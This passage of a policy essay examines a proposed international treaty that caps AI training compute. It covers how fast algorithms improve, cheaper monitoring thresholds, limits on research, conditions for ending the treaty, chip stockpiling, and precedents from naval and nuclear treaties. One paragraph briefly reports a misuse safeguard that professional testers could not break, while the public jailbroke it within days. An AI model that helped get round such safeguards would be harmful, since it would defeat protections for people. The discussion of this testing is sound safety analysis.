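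Some newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the smallest training run that reached each level of ability shrank. The median is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The method is shaky, since the fall ranged from twofold at one level of ability to nearly 30,000-fold at another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

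*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure of 2.1 for 2012 to 2023.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | After three years, a run at the cap matches a run today of | Time until the 16-chip limit falls to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 9 times the cap | 3.7 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 27 times the cap | 2.5 years |
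| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1,000 times the cap | 14 months |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60-fold | 216,000 times the cap | 8 months |

The 60-fold figure describes how fast developers catch up with an ability others have already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older model, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. Under the MIRI draft, existing large models would remain available for distillation, so small permitted models might soon come close to them. Surpassing the existing models is harder, and the treaty is mainly meant to prevent that. The slower estimates are therefore probably more relevant to superintelligence, though the fast ones matter if existing models are already dangerous.

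A cap on compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer techniques from a small model one at a time and found that most had each cut the compute needed by less than half. They attribute 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that save more in larger runs. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In small runs, all the improvements of those years together cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 100, compared with the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated. If some improvements help only in very large runs, researchers under a cap could neither discover nor use them.

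This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but the largest experiment used only about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap, and none tested better data or the newer training methods for reasoning. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* similarly presents a model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper notes that its model excludes the possibility of AI systems speeding up AI research without more chips. The MIRI draft might allow this, because it permits existing models to run.

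### From a few companies to many small owners

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the cap and the cluster limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If the cluster limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 16 chips to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. At 2025 prices, the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would cost about $500,000 at the start, $56,000 after two years and $19,000 after three.

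Cheaper hardware makes this worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement at about 1.3-fold a year, which would lower the three-year figure to about $8,400. The draft's restrictions on chip research would slow the part of the fall that comes from hardware. Otherwise, inspectors who began with a few large companies would soon be visiting university departments and small animation studios, and later the owners of expensive gaming computers.

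Governments would also have trouble finding small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists options for governments if developers learned to train one model across many small sites. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or give the job to intelligence agencies. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable".

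The politics would also change as the cap was lowered to keep up with better algorithms. At first, the cap would restrict a few rich companies, and most voters would hardly notice it. Later it would restrict people who had never tried to build anything dangerous, and by then the treaty's success might have made the danger seem remote. A government could avoid that argument by leaving the cap alone and letting the treaty quietly weaken. Owners of existing large models would support lowering the cap because that would protect their rents, but their support would do little to reassure everyone else.

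### Restricting research

Governments that do not want to inspect ever smaller computers can try to slow the improvement in algorithms. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it necessary, partly because algorithms improve steadily each year and partly because progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A jump like that could make the limits obsolete before officials noticed. Another approach to AI might need few specialised chips, or none. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

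Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

How much the treaty harms science depends on how well officials can separate general methods from particular uses. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will barely affect fields outside AI, but accept that the rules within AI may have to be fairly broad. However, a method that trains a chatbot with less computing may also train a weather model with less. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper on machine translation, which an official might well have classed as a harmless application. Under the MIRI draft, a scientist with a new training method could test it freely only up to 10^22 FLOP. Someone who made a restricted discovery by accident would report it to a government office instead of publishing it. Researchers would also lose improvements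 that save electricity, because they also make a secret project easier to hide.

Such secrecy has precedents. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Until 1996 the United States also treated encryption as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had to sue for the right to publish an encryption program. Encryption is a closer comparison with AI than bomb design is, because software companies and the public needed it for ordinary purposes.

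Enforcing limits on research would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people and that millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. They acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach unnoticed. Barnett adds that a state might refuse to open its secret research programmes to inspectors even if none of them broke the rules. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing people will reveal much less.

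The restrictions would probably slow algorithmic progress considerably, because most of it now comes from large companies and published papers. But even slow progress would add up over a moratorium meant to last decades. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the 16-chip limit would still have to fall to one chip within seven years. To delay that for 20 years, governments would have to hold the yearly improvement to about 15%.

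### When members should loosen the cap

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich asks how an agreement with a cap should end. He found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed states what would count as success. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. He favors raising the cap one step each time members meet a condition.

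Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy, which he ranks highest, is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. Sovereignty comes second and means that members keep a plausible way out if they change their minds. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that members have met the condition, and precedent is whether something similar has worked before. In ranking the criteria, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would presumably care more about sovereignty.

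| What would loosen or end the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of a joint project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
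| Progress in safety research and in society's preparations | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Some of these ratings look generous. A quiet period under a ban is weak evidence of what would happen without one, as Finke notes, and someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research scores best on accuracy, but members would have to agree on a test. Finke describes a safeguard against misuse that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without finding a way to make the model answer all ten harmful requests. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a treaty that relied on the testers' result would have loosened the cap too early.

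Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members could respond if a holdout started building one. Without such a holdout, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

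If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run at MIRI's cap would after five years match one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, more than ten times what GPT-4 took. Unless members lowered the cap or restricted research, much of the treaty's restraint would have disappeared before they voted on whether to end it.

What happens to the limits if members can't agree matters as much as how long the treaty lasts. Under Finke's plan, the limits lapse unless members agree to continue, so a government that wants to race only has to refuse. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its limits stay unless both founders agree to loosen them. China could then refuse because it expected to lose the race that followed, or demand chips in return for agreeing. The same problem arises if the limits end only when a particular state joins a joint project, since that state can keep them in force by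 staying out. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the next phase if unanimity seemed unlikely.

### What companies and states do before the end

If developers expect the cap to end, they will prepare by stockpiling AI chips. They can earn money by running existing models on the chips until then, so a stockpile costs little to keep. A company with 100,000 H100s serving customers could switch them to training on the day the cap expires. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, and with fast enough links between the chips, it would pass the old cap in less than three hours. In four months it could perform about 10^27 operations, a thousand times the cap.

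Because chips last only a few years, companies would buy many of theirs shortly before the treaty ended, which would raise prices for everyone else. The MIRI draft limits yearly chip production to prevent such a build-up. Barnett warns that states may also stockpile chips before a ban begins, so that they have unmonitored ones afterwards. Companies could also prepare for the treaty's end by keeping their training teams together and collecting ideas they were not yet allowed to try.

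A known end date also makes cheating more attractive, because the threat of retaliation weakens near the end, as in the many-round game of Abraham and colleagues. The possibility of an extension preserves some of that threat, which is an argument for Finke's two extra years.

Other companies would lobby to keep the ban. In the earlier Cournot example, an owner of an existing large model earns 500 a year more under a cap than in a race, so a two-year extension is worth 1,000 to it. Finke expects lobbying at the renewal conference, where companies that profit from the cap would make arguments about safety and companies that want it gone would make arguments about growth. To discourage hoarding, members could announce that they would raise the cap slowly no matter how much anyone had stockpiled.

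### How three arms treaties ended

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It did not limit the number of cruisers up to 10,000 tons, so navies built many of almost exactly that size until another treaty limited those in 1930. AI developers under a cap on compute would similarly put their effort into algorithms and data.

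Any member could end the Washington treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Japanese designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in 1936 that let them raise their limits if other countries exceeded them, and in 1938 they raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. This let them respond to a rival without abandoning every restriction. An AI treaty could include a similar clause to deal with countries that refuse to join.

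The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date. It restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and either side could leave at six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The MIRI draft uses almost the same words for its withdrawal condition. In 1999, while the treaty was still in force, Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and rogue states.

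Some effects of leaving a treaty can take many years to appear. The United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect in June 2002. The next day, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. There was no immediate arms race, and both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and called them a response to the American withdrawal.

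New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Its term was ten years, with one extension of up to five years allowed, which the two governments agreed on in early 2021, just before the treaty would have expired. Inspections had stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Finke's plan could fail in the same way if relations between the United States and China collapsed during the two-year extension, because members would have to negotiate a new agreement while relations were bad.

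All three treaties dealt with weapons that take years to build. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice, so its rivals had time to start building larger ships. Under an AI treaty, the chips would already be running. If members tripled MIRI's cap every year instead of removing it, the cap would take more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which the company with 100,000 chips could otherwise perform in four months.
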